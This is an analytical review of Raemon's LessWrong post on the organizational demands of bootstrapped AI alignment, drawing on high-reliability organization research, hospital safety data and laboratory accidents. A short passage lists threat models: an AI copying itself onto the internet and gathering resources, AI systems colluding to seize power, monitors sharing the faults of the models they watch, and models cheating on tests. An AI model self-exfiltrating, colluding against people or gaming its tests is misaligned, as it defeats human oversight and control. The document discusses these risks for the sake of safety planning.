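# Raemon's argument that "Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard

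## The plan and why an organization may fail to carry it out

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in line with human intent and values. It is most pressing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI defines AGI slightly differently, as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same article quotes a lab employee who thought there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

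One proposal for aligning AI is to have AI do much of the work: people align a weak system, use it to help align a stronger one, and so on. In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, published on 17 March 2023, Raemon, a member of the small team behind the forum LessWrong, discusses what this plan would demand of the company carrying it out. The post is more about management than machine learning. Raemon argues that the plan depends on a culture of care and a real ability to stop, that AI companies may have neither, and that people inside them feel too little urgency about this. LessWrong's moderators "curated" the post (selected it for wider circulation) within three weeks, and voters in the forum's 2023 Review ranked it just outside the top thirty of about two hundred posts.

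### The four steps

"Carefully bootstrapped alignment" is Raemon's name for a family of plans, which run roughly like this:

1. Build weak AI and use it to work out how to align stronger AI.
2. Use a mix of those techniques to keep the AI in check while raising its abilities bit by bit, so that it can do more alignment work at each level.
3. Run the organization well enough that people really do apply the techniques every time, and halt the project if the next version would be too dangerous, until someone has a better solution.
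4. End up with powerful, aligned AGI, and do something useful with it.

Raemon first heard a version of the plan from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, and sketched it from memory of a 2022 talk by Shlegeris. In the plan, several AI assistants help with alignment research. At first they do little more than find connections in the existing literature. Later, once people are confident that it is safe, one of them might be a weak general agent. Other AI systems monitor the assistants, and people test all of these systems before giving them more power.

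The other model was OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working at every level of ability, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. They gave two reasons for optimism. The first was that judging research is easier than producing it, so human researchers could move to reviewing the AI's work. The second was that the AI would need human-level skill only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general-purpose system. They also warned that the plan could fail because the weakest AI able to help might be too dangerous to use unless it had already been aligned.

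Most of the debate over such plans is about whether weak AI can help with the hard parts, and whether the techniques will still work once the AI is much smarter than its makers. Raemon grants both for the sake of argument and looks at the third step, which advocates tend to assume without saying so. That step is worth examining because even people who think the technical steps can succeed do not think they are enough. Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that researchers have a real shot at safely automating alignment research, but he still counted too little time and too little investment among the extremely serious ways to fail. He offered no clever answer to either. Developers have to put in the work and make the time, and making the time means holding back capabilities.

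A company may also need restraint as soon as it has AI that can help with alignment. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* points out that an assistant that is good at alignment research will probably be good at AI research in general, so the rest of the company can use it to build AGI sooner. Leike had responded to this worry by arguing that AI research would probably be automated anyway, so building an alignment assistant would not change the overall pace. He may be right, but then the plan works only if alignment takes little extra effort, or if the company has a long lead and enough discipline to hold off on building a system it could otherwise build.

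### Being ready to stop

The third step depends on a condition that, as far as Raemon knew, Shlegeris and OpenAI had not spelled out. Each time a company is about to make one of its systems more capable, the people in charge have to ask, concretely, whether the next generation is safe to run. Raemon gives a range of examples of what might go wrong. A system could copy itself onto the internet and slowly gather resources. Several systems could collude to take power away from people. Society could drift towards whatever its machines can measure, without any dramatic event. A system might even simulate conscious beings who suffer. There could also be failures nobody has thought of yet.

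Any one of these dangers would be enough, so being confident that one of them won't happen is little reassurance. For example, a person who is sure that AI will not leap ahead overnight has not ruled out a slow loss of control that no one notices. If five independent dangers each had a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Those numbers are only an illustration, and real dangers would not be independent.

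Raemon therefore argues that an indefinite pause must be a real option at every increase in capability, and that the pause must last until someone has answered the safety questions satisfactorily. Everyone with power in the organization must also see readiness to stop as one of their main duties. That includes the engineers who do much of the hard thinking, because they could take what they know to another company. A team that doesn't meet this central condition has, in Raemon's words, a plan to "build AGI and cause a catastrophic outcome".

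Taken literally, that is too strong. If alignment turns out to be easy, a team that could never have stopped will still avoid disaster, by luck. A better defense of the condition is Scott Garrabrant's argument, cited in the post's reading list, that nobody can trust a "yes" from a process that could not have produced a "no". Suppose a company's safety review approves every model. It approves safe and unsafe models alike with probability 1, so no number of approvals changes the odds that a model is safe. A pause with a fixed end date has a similar defect, since work resumes whether or not anyone has found an answer.

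### What gets in the way

Working carefully takes time, and employees who do not believe in the danger will look for shortcuts. They may skip a check or "goodhart" it, which means satisfying a rule or measure while defeating its purpose. Raemon thinks it is hard to hire only people who take the risk seriously, and hard to train the others. The doubters are sometimes right, since many security procedures only look protective and some engineers have been through testing regimes that wasted their time. Pointless rules also teach people that rules are there to get around, and they may carry that habit over to a rule that matters. So the company has to find practices that help and that its researchers have good reason to believe in. Raemon had heard about much the same problem in biological laboratories.

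Even if the staff care, somebody still has to notice that it is time to pause. The signs may be subtle, and even well-informed people miss things when they are not actively looking. They are especially bad at noticing inconvenient facts, and this one would require them to abandon a major plan.

Raemon draws on experience as a manager to explain, in convincing detail, why the pause itself would be difficult. People who sit around waiting for direction make it hard for a manager to think. The manager can tell them to do nothing, but this is awkward and demoralizing. Telling them to find something useful to do is easier, but they may then carry on improving the AI unsupervised. Giving them real work takes the manager's attention away from the dangerous system. The staff also wonder whether they are about to lose their jobs, and their worry puts pressure on the people deciding. A plan for the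 pause does not help with this if the employees have never heard of it. Raemon had seen managers put off a decision they knew was right simply because talking about it was tense.

If researchers who push capabilities forward disagree with a pause, they can also quit and do the same work at another company, which moves the danger there. In *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, Nikola Jurkovic (2023) explained how this can deter a company from pausing at all. The people most affected by a pause are those who train the most capable models. They tend to have high status and long service, so they can rally the rest of the workforce, and they have skills and inside knowledge that would speed up a rival. A company that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause. If it pauses anyway, its staff drift to companies that did not, which helps more developers reach the capabilities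 that prompted the pause. Jurkovic had in mind the recent employee revolt at OpenAI after the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Jurkovic proposed several remedies. A company could warn its employees when a pause looks likely within the next year, perhaps using an internal prediction market. It could keep an up-to-date plan of who would do what, offer unhappy employees paid leave (possibly for years), and praise those who accept the sacrifice. Companies could also promise one another to pause. A commenter added what may be the most practical suggestion, which is to pay employees mainly in money that keeps its value if the company stops, rather than in shares of future profits. Employees who hold such shares are poor judges of whether to train the next model because their wealth depends on it.

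Jurkovic claimed to know almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves and assumed that they had basically no plans for a pause. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's policy did contain a commitment to plan for one. Participants also disagreed about how hard it would be to move people to other work. One knew of few large companies that had switched a big part of their workforce within days or weeks, and suggested that every employee might have a "pause role" ready, but admitted that the right work would depend on what had caused the pause. Another thought that software companies reorganize on this scale quite often, and that the people who keep servers running or clean data hardly care what the servers and data are for. On that view, only a fairly small group of researchers would need new projects. That is a fair answer to Raemon's worry about idle staff, but it does little to address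 the risk of people leaving, since those who leave are likely to come from that small group.

*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a later LessWrong post, proposes starting earlier, at recruitment. The company would tell each new employee that it plans by default to pause at some point, and that their shares may then lose much of their value. People who could not accept this would presumably not join. One commenter doubted that any leading lab could stop and then turn smoothly to safety research, because by then its staff would have a culture of building ever larger models, pending deals that would make them rich, and a strong attachment to the project. This objection also counts against Raemon's condition, since the motive to continue is strongest at the labs where a pause matters most.

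### Whether the company would follow the plan at all

Before it faces any of these obstacles, the company has to choose this plan over others and adopt all of it. Raemon imagines a safety team that successfully sets up the slow, careful project while the product teams and the teams building larger models never agree to it. Those teams keep moving ahead, and the safety team ends up studying systems that matter less and less.

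Michael Dickens took this doubt further in 2025, when some form of bootstrapping was already central to the published plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These plans depend on a company using its human-level AI for alignment research. But AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small share of them to alignment. Dickens saw no reason to expect them to assign AI researchers differently. Companies could still give the usual excuse that they must keep advancing to stay competitive, since the runner-up would be only a few months behind. A company might answer that current systems are far from dangerous and that it will change course when that is no longer true. Dickens would find this more believable from a company that already put safety first.

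One reply was that the share of resources spent on alignment need not be large. If a company keeps spending 5 percent on alignment, the alignment workforce becomes more capable along with everything else. Alignment might even advance faster than capabilities, because capabilities research needs enormous computing power and may run short of it, while much safety research needs less. Dickens accepted that this was possible but expected alignment to fall behind. Neither side offered measurements. The 5 percent argument is also an incomplete reply to Raemon, because a fixed share of the budget gives nobody the power to stop the other 95 percent if alignment does fall behind.

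### Top three or top seven

People at AI companies agreed with Raemon that these problems were hard and needed thought, but they disagreed about how high a priority to give "organizational adequacy". Raemon uses this term for the particular competence, culture and authority needed to develop dangerous AI safely, as distinct from general trustworthiness. Raemon estimates that people at the companies put it somewhere in their top seven priorities, but thinks it has to be in the top three, or the company will not achieve it and will inevitably end up causing a catastrophe.

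Raemon gives three reasons an organization may fail to carry out the plan. An organization can have only a few priorities, and if it declares ten, several will be neglected. Changing a culture takes sustained attention from someone who notices when it has gone subtly wrong and corrects it. A project also needs an owner with the authority to get it done, who need not be the chief executive but must have the chief executive's clear backing.

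The second support depends on Raemon's view that the problem is one of culture and not of process, which may be the crux. A process specifies which checks to run, but someone who does not share its purpose can run every check and still defeat it. A project that repeats the same decision at each new level of capability provides many occasions to do so. A reader who has more faith in well-designed rules will find the top-three claim less compelling. Raemon openly doubts that the argument will persuade, and bases it on a decade of trying to bring about difficult cultural changes. It is therefore testimony from one person's experience, mostly outside companies of this kind, and the numbers "three" and "seven" express urgency and do not come from a count.

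An early commenter thought Raemon had been too hopeful, arguing that a company can have only one top priority. If that priority is anything other than adequacy, it will override adequacy too often when they conflict, and if it is adequacy, the company will probably never get started. The commenter pointed to a thread by the engineer Dan Luu, which Raemon reposted the next day as *Dan Luu on "You can only communicate one top priority"* (2023).

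When Luu worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, colleagues said the biggest risk to the business was more global outages, which could drive away major customers for good. Yet the vice presidents talked only about moving fast. Luu asked why and was told that a mixed message would achieve nothing, because people would use reliability to justify shipping late and speed to justify shipping something unreliable. Luu found this odd at first but came to agree, having never since seen a nuanced message work in a major part of a large company, though it had worked at a startup. Raemon's earlier post *You Get About Five Words* is about the same loss of detail when a message has to reach many people.

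The end of the Azure story is also awkward for Raemon's argument. Microsoft's leaders eventually switched their message from speed to reliability, and by an outside measure Luu had seen, Azure overtook Google's cloud on reliability and came close to Amazon's. An AI company proposes roughly the same sequence when it says it will accelerate now and pause later. But Azure survived its outages and could learn from them, and a company that pauses too late with a dangerous AI may not get that chance.

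Raemon partly conceded the point, now thinking that leaders may be able to communicate only one top priority to their employees, but that a small leadership team can hold several at once. Anything outside the team's top three would be at serious risk of neglect, and anything outside its top five would be as good as abandoned. Raemon added that "priority" might not be the right word. This preserves the top-three claim for executives, but it is hard to reconcile with the condition that every engineer with influence must treat readiness to stop as a main duty. If employees absorb only one message, and it is speed, they will not be ready to stop, whatever the leaders privately rank second. A commenter on the Luu post suggested that large organizations handle this by writing the nuance into rules and using a single value to guide daily decisions. That may be the best answer available, but it relies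 on process where Raemon wanted culture. The other possible solution is Luu's exception for startups.

### The advice

Raemon advises anyone starting an AI company, or running a small one that hopes to build AGI, to stay small until they are confident in its culture and have a plan for keeping that culture as the company grows, and to err on the side of waiting longer. Competition makes this advice hard to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published in 2022, is a forerunner of Raemon's argument. Its six requirements are trustworthy command, the ability to keep research secret, strong security, commitment to the common good, a staff who all expect alignment to be very hard, and enough resources to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious projects. A company that stays small will struggle to meet the last requirement.

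Raemon asks more of leaders of large companies, who should make reshaping the culture an explicit priority and finish before the company is working on AGI that is actually dangerous. Their model should be high reliability organizations, such as nuclear aircraft carriers, which do complex, dangerous work with very few serious failures. Raemon wants the change to begin immediately, partly because a similar effort at a hospital group seemed to take about eight years, and some people expected AGI sooner.

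Researchers and middle managers usually cannot set strategy, but they can improve communication between departments and up and down the hierarchy. Raemon expects this communication to be mediocre at most large companies. Improving it is useful in itself, and a company will not pause in time if the engineer who sees the warning sign cannot reach the person who can stop the work.

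## What studies of high reliability organizations show

Raemon's model for a careful AI company comes from research that began in the 1980s. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues observed high reliability organizations at work, including air traffic control, flight operations on aircraft carriers and a nuclear power plant. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) list the traits these researchers thought the organizations shared: technical expertise, stable technical processes, a high priority on safety, attention to problems and a habit of learning from them.

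It is less clear which organizations count as high reliability organizations. Roberts suggested counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and including it if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that nearly any hazardous business passes this test, because it could fail at any second of the day. They would compare accident rates instead, and note that the rate for aircraft carrier landings is rather high.

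The organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned the research into advice in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. Raemon reviewed this literature in a 2022 LessWrong post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, and copied a summary of the book into its appendix as the best guide available to using the lessons elsewhere. Raemon repeated the summary in the comments on *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, with a warning that not all of it would carry over to an AI lab. It gives five principles:

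1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong. If two aircraft almost collide on a carrier's deck, the crew does not conclude that the system worked.
2. Reluctance to simplify. NASA did the opposite before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. People there classed the damage to the shuttle as a "tile problem", a matter for maintenance, and so played down its importance.
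3. Sensitivity to operations. A deck crew watches the aircraft that are landing and taking off, and leaves the wider strategy to others.
4. Commitment to resilience. The organization expects surprises and prepares to recover from them, for instance by training for emergencies that will probably never happen.
5. Deference to expertise. In a crisis the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, so a technician who understands a failing pump may overrule a senior manager.

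The fifth principle is the closest to Raemon's condition that engineers as well as executives must be ready to stop. It also seems to be one of the harder ones to adopt. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) describes interviews at a Canadian children's hospital. Most interviewees could name safety measures that put the first three principles into practice, but the hospital had made less progress on the last two.

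### Whether good organization is enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a much gloomier conclusion after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his normal accident theory, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects the others. When a system has both properties, small failures combine faster than operators can make sense of them. Perrow thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, or "normal", and that nobody should build one if an accident would be catastrophic.

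Scott Sagan extended this view with a history of near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons. Perrow and Sagan both argued that backups can make matters worse, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring in case the first failed. The first O-ring's failure caused the second to fail, and having a spare had helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. The plan Raemon describes also relies on backups, in the form of AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If a company builds the monitors from the same model as the systems they watch, both may well have the same faults.

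Leveson and colleagues find neither side convincing. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. He put manufacturing at the safe end of his chart, but oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The other side's favorite counterexamples are also weak. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The near misses Sagan describes could be evidence of either good luck or good defenses.

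If Leveson and colleagues are right, safety depends on design as well as culture. Carefully bootstrapped alignment is an attempt at loose coupling, since it breaks AGI development into steps and lets the company stop between them. A company that trains the next model before it understands the last one gives up that slack, whatever its culture. Perrow's theory remains a problem for Raemon's advice, because people do not understand the inner workings of large AI models well enough to predict how they will interact. Even an organization with excellent habits may be unable to foresee the accident it needs to prevent.

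### The eight-year argument

Raemon uses hospitals to show how long it can take an organization to become highly reliable. Around 2007, some healthcare organizations noticed how often they killed patients by accident and set out to become more like nuclear aircraft carriers. One was Genesis Health System, which ran five hospitals in Iowa. A graph in a Genesis report showed the rate of serious accidents falling over about eight years while the group overhauled its management and culture. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* compares this timeline with forecasts of AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the odds of AGI by 2030 at 50/50, so a company that was not yet highly reliable had no time to spare.

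By this estimate, a company that started in March 2023, when the post appeared, would finish in 2031, a year after the date Legg gave a 50% chance. One that started at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2034.

Raemon did not put much weight on the graph, because the report did not explain the term "serious safety event rate" and Raemon was unsure whether to believe the healthcare industry's claims of success at all. Raemon's point was that even on an optimistic reading, the improvement had taken eight years.

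Cincinnati Children's, on its *Serious Safety Events* page, defines a serious safety event as a variation from expected practice that is followed by death, moderate or severe permanent harm, or significant temporary harm. The hospital calculates the number of events per 10,000 patient days, adjusted to account for outpatients. Studies differ somewhat in their thresholds for a serious event.

The published study of the Genesis program is Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018), *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*. The program had seven elements: safety rounds, oversight teams, short team meetings called huddles, safety coaches, recognition for staff who caught errors, training, and a "red rule". In hospitals, a red rule is usually one so important that work stops if anyone breaks it. Cropper and colleagues report a steady fall in serious events over nine years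 and a rise in the number of safety success stories that staff submitted. They say the parallel trends "highly suggest" that the program worked.

Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2019) report in *Evidence Brief*, a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, that Genesis went from 8.1 serious events per 100,000 days of care in 2009 to none in 2017. The study's nine years presumably include both 2009 and 2017.

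Four of the paper's five authors worked at Genesis, and a Genesis committee evaluated the events. That is normal for this kind of research, but deciding whether an injury resulted from a departure from good practice takes some judgment, and people who have promised to reach zero have a reason to judge leniently. Raemon fears this kind of goodharting at AI companies.

The larger weakness is that Genesis had no comparison group. Harm fell and kept falling for years, but a before-and-after study cannot show why, because hospitals everywhere were adopting electronic records and better treatments in the same period. A single year with no events is also weaker evidence than it looks. If events occur independently, a hospital that averages three a year will have none in about 5 percent of years (e⁻³), and one that averages one a year will have none in about 37 percent.

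### What other hospitals achieved

Besides Genesis, Veazie and colleagues found three broad programs, all in children's hospitals, that reported large falls in serious events. Two larger efforts pooled data from many hospitals. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews one of them, a study of a national network called Solutions for Patient Safety. The other, *Factors Related to Serious Safety Events* (Burrus, Hall and colleagues, 2021), covers 44 hospitals that share their safety data. The table puts all the rates on the same scale, but some hospitals probably appear in more than one row, and days were not all counted the same way.

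| Hospitals | Period | Serious events per 10,000 patient days | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati Children's | 2005 to 2009 | 0.9 to 0.3 | −67% | Veazie and colleagues |
| Nationwide Children's | 2010 to 2012 | 1.15 to 0.19 | −83% | Veazie and colleagues |
| Eight Ohio children's hospitals | about two years, to October 2012 | 0.9 to about 0.4 | −55% | Veazie and colleagues |
| Genesis | 2009 to 2017 | 0.81 to 0 | −100% | Veazie and colleagues |
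| National children's network | 2012 to 2015 | 0.77 to 0.52 | −32% | Morales and colleagues |
| 44 children's hospitals | 2015 to 2018 | 0.71 to 0.41 | −42% | Burrus and colleagues |

A hospital with 100,000 patient days a year would go from 7.7 serious events to 5.2 if it matched the national network's rate. A count of about eight varies by nearly three from year to year through chance alone, so a single hospital could not tell this improvement from luck. Pooled studies are valuable because they include many more events. Burrus and colleagues had 830 events from 44 hospitals, although the typical hospital had only about three a year.

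None of these studies had a concurrent comparison group either. One consulting firm, Healthcare Performance Improvement, helped all four programs that Veazie and colleagues describe, and many of the hospitals in this literature were performing well before they began. Veazie and colleagues rate the strength of the evidence as low. They also see a dose-response relationship, with longer-running programs improving more, but their own figures fit this poorly because Nationwide's 83 percent took two years and Cincinnati's 67 percent took four.

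The general trend can matter a lot, as results from the national network show. Its hospitals reported significant reductions in eight of nine common kinds of harm, such as infections and falls. When researchers later followed 99 hospitals in the network and adjusted for trends already under way, they found improvement in only three of eight kinds of harm.

### Studies with some kind of comparison

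Three studies compare hospitals with one another, and they are less encouraging. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, asked whether children's hospitals that scored higher on high-reliability practice harmed fewer patients. They had usable data from 25 of the 95 hospitals in the network. Each hospital rated itself on leadership, safety culture and process improvement. The outcome was a count of infections, falls, drug errors and similar harms, which is not the same as a count of serious safety events. The overall score had no significant link with harm, but the safety-culture score did, with each extra point associated with 37 percent lower odds of being in a worse quartile for harm.

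This is weak evidence for Raemon's view that culture matters more than process. Only the culture score showed a significant link, but the two estimates are close, with odds ratios of 0.63 for culture (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95) and 0.75 for process (0.41 to 1.28). With 25 hospitals, the study cannot show which link is stronger. Randall and colleagues also tested four scores, so the one significant result could be due to chance.

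*A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that the US Department of Veterans Affairs tried at one Missouri hospital from 2016 to 2018. Safety culture improved, and staff reported more low-harm events. Compared with the department's other hospitals, deaths and complications fell, but the rate of serious safety events did not change.

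The department then extended the approach to all its hospitals. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compares the 18 facilities that began in 2019 with the other 121. Culture scores rose everywhere, with larger gains at the early starters in areas such as openness about errors. The early starters also reported more events, but the two groups did not differ significantly in serious events. This is the closest the literature comes to a controlled test, but it is a weak one because the other 121 facilities started their own programs only a year or two later, in 2020 and 2021, and the comparison took place during a pandemic.

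Morales and colleagues reviewed eleven studies from 2016 to 2025, without grading their quality, and conclude that adopting these principles improves patient safety. They call the evidence on serious events mixed, with two studies showing a reduction and two showing none. They count the Missouri hospital as one of the reductions, but Sculli and colleagues report in their abstract that its serious event rate was unchanged, and the review's own table records a fall only in near misses that might have caused serious harm. The review also wrongly describes the hospitals in the veterans' system that started the program later as not having adopted it. With these corrections, only the national network's before-and-after study shows fewer serious events.

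The null results do not prove that the programs fail. Serious events are so rare that all three comparisons could have missed a real effect, and a hospital that is improving can look worse because its staff have become more willing to report errors. Vogus and colleagues cite a study of nursing units in which each extra point on a seven-point scale of high-reliability practice was associated with 25 percent fewer medication errors and 37 percent fewer falls. Overall, hospitals can probably change their culture deliberately within a few years, but the evidence that this prevents the worst outcomes is much weaker.

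### How long it takes

Useful improvement could therefore take less or more than eight years. Nationwide reported most of its gains within two years. Genesis described a steady decline, so roughly half of it would have come in the first four years. An AI company with plenty of money and determined leaders might move at least as fast as a children's hospital.

Eight years is not an upper bound either. One objection to Raemon's comparison on LessWrong was that hospitals are not highly reliable organizations. Chassin and Loeb (2013) made the same point in *High-Reliability Health Care*, writing that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout. Vogus and colleagues, however, cite a survey of the children's network in which 80 percent of hospitals said they were "approaching high reliability". The objection does not refute the post, because Raemon had presented hospitals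 as organizations trying to become reliable. But it does mean that the eight years are only the time one group took to reduce one kind of harm, and a company that needs to be as reliable as a nuclear carrier may need much longer.

Safety improvements can also reverse. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* (Ehret, Hemway et al., 2025) reports that the rate of serious safety events at American children's hospitals had risen over two years, largely because a surge of sick children in late 2022 accelerated staff turnover. AI companies that grow quickly have a similar problem, since at any given time many of their employees are new.

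Raemon's practical conclusion still holds, but with weaker support. Even the fast programs took about two years, and they needed outside help, committed leaders and money. Nationwide increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. A company that waits until it sees a dangerous model to begin such a change cannot expect to finish in time. But if two years is enough, a company that expects AGI in 2035 can reasonably wait a while, so Raemon's case for starting now depends more on the forecast of AGI than on the evidence from hospitals.

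### Whether the lessons carry over to AI research

Raemon expected AI companies to have a harder time than hospitals. In a hospital, the stakes are obvious, nobody wants to kill a patient, and the staff usually find out when something goes wrong. Failures in AI may be harder to see and far more damaging.

Hospitals get less feedback on the worst outcomes than this suggests, because a typical children's hospital has about three serious events a year. They learn mainly from smaller errors and near misses. That method should transfer well to an AI company, which can record each time a model cheats on a test or an engineer skips a check, and investigate as if the result had been serious.

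An AI company has no way to confirm that fewer small failures mean fewer large ones. A hospital can eventually compare its near misses with its deaths. The veterans' hospitals improved their culture scores and their reporting, then checked for a change in serious events and found no detectable one. An AI company with the same encouraging scores could not check them against a count of catastrophes until one had happened, when it would be too late to use the result.

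Another difference, which may matter more, is how well an organization understands its technology. La Porte and Paula Consolini had described high reliability organizations as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", so the hard part was doing a well-understood job correctly every time. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the space shuttle, which at any given time had over 3,000 waivers for problems NASA had not fully resolved. AI research is much more like the shuttle. Its purpose is to build things nobody has built before, so a company can follow every procedure and still not know whether the next model is safe.

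The organizations in the original studies could also stop without losing much. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when safety hardly conflicted with any other goal and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues argue that war changes this, because speed then competes with safety. Their evidence is thin because they found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war, and one of their two examples, the USS Vincennes, was a cruiser. Still, an AI company that pauses may lose customers, staff and its lead over its rivals, and the carrier studies don't show how well a culture of reliability holds up under that kind of pressure.

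## First-hand accounts from laboratories and engineering

Raemon thought biological laboratories might be a better comparison for AI companies than hospitals, particularly laboratories doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* relies on a conversation with one former laboratory worker, who described an industry with plenty of regulation and enforcement, and stricter requirements for more dangerous experiments. But because precautions were inconvenient and slowed the work, staff generally did as little for safety as they could get away with, and leaders tried to get their laboratory into the lowest risk category they could argue for. Raemon thought this was about as good as anyone could expect from people, and that AI companies fell far below it.

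Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), which Anthropic later used as a model for its own AI safety levels. The choice of level leaves some room for argument. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, explain that the right level depends on both the pathogen and what the staff will do with it. This makes the story about leaders plausible, but it doesn't show how many of them behave this way.

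After talking to more people in biology, Raemon added a comment that is more sympathetic to the staff. Some of the rules are too strict, such as one that tells people to wash their hands for 15 minutes if they get something on them. Workers have a pretty good idea of how dangerous their materials are, so they assume such rules exist to protect the institution from blame. Raemon suggested that a laboratory should work out a correct protocol, and perhaps separate the rules that matter from the rest, so that people don't learn to ignore them all.

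Another commenter's wife had worked with covid and other viruses in a BSL-3 laboratory. Her colleagues had advanced degrees and had completed about a month of safety training and an exam. Even so, when a protective suit signaled that it needed a new filter or battery, they decided it could wait. They also put off replacing ultraviolet lamps and stayed up all night to finish experiments, and someone was rumored to have brought in a mobile phone. The commenter thought people had relaxed because nothing bad had happened so far.

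This is second-hand testimony about one laboratory, and some details may be inaccurate, since the positive-pressure suits it mentions are more typical of BSL-4. But a single case is enough to show that intelligence, training and obvious danger do not guarantee care. This matters for any AI company that expects its researchers to be careful because they understand the risk. Finding out how common such neglect is, and whether it causes accidents, requires accident records.

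### What the accident records add

Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 250 reports covering 712 infections between 2000 and 2024 in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*. The main risk factors were needlestick injuries and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment. Research laboratories also often reported inadequate decontamination. These findings fit the stories, but the researchers warn that most causes are unknown or under-reported.

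An earlier review, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), attributed 69.3 percent of 309 infections to procedural errors. Of those roughly 214 cases, 150 involved *Salmonella* Typhimurium, mostly from a single outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and employees of clinical ones. Excluding that bacterium, the share falls to about 41 percent (64 of 155). "Procedural error" also covers poor training and clumsy technique, so even the lower figure overstates how often people knowingly cut corners.

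Canada has better data because its licensed laboratories must report exposures. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 confirmed incidents. Of these, 62 percent involved "human factors", a category that doesn't separate deliberate shortcuts from honest mistakes, and 38 percent involved problems with written procedures (the categories overlap). In some of the latter, staff may have followed a procedure that was wrong for the task, which would support Raemon's point about bad rules, but the category also includes failures to follow a good one.

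*Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) offers little support for the theory that people grow overconfident. Of 1,058 people exposed from 2016 to 2024, 36 developed a confirmed or suspected infection. These 36 had a median of 4.5 years of experience, compared with 8 years for the others. However, the effect is negligible, and the study compares exposed people only with one another, so it can't show whether veterans have more accidents than beginners.

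In surveys cited by Garbuglia and colleagues, which measure neglect more directly, between 2 and 17 percent of young researchers did not consistently follow basic safety practices. People may be reluctant to admit such lapses, but these figures are still far from showing an industry where nearly everyone does the minimum.

The strict categories also seem to reduce harm. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analyzed 1,126 incidents and found that higher containment was protective in their models of deaths and outbreaks. If so, a leader who argues a laboratory into a lower category is giving up protection.

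Raemon's post goes further and calls it fairly likely that the covid pandemic began with a laboratory leak, in which case the existing precautions were not enough. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of covid, and the White House returned to the subject in July 2026, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). This is the American government's position, but the origin is disputed and there is no scientific consensus that it was a leak.

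The argument does not depend on covid. Garbuglia and colleagues list six escapes of the original SARS virus from high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. They also link expired disinfectant to a 2019 outbreak of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the Chinese city of Lanzhou, where health officials had counted 10,528 cases by November 2020. So pathogens do escape from regulated facilities, sometimes through the kind of neglect the commenter described. But a damaged wastewater pipe caused the British foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2007, and a careful attitude among bench staff would not have fixed the pipe.

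### Paying people to find faults

Yoav Hollander, who helped invent some of the testing methods used for computer chips and autonomous vehicles, suggested in the comments on Raemon's post that chip and vehicle companies are more like AI companies than most high reliability organizations are. Unlike most of those organizations, chip and vehicle companies build something new in stages and try hard to keep faults out, because a bad enough fault can destroy a project worth billions of dollars.

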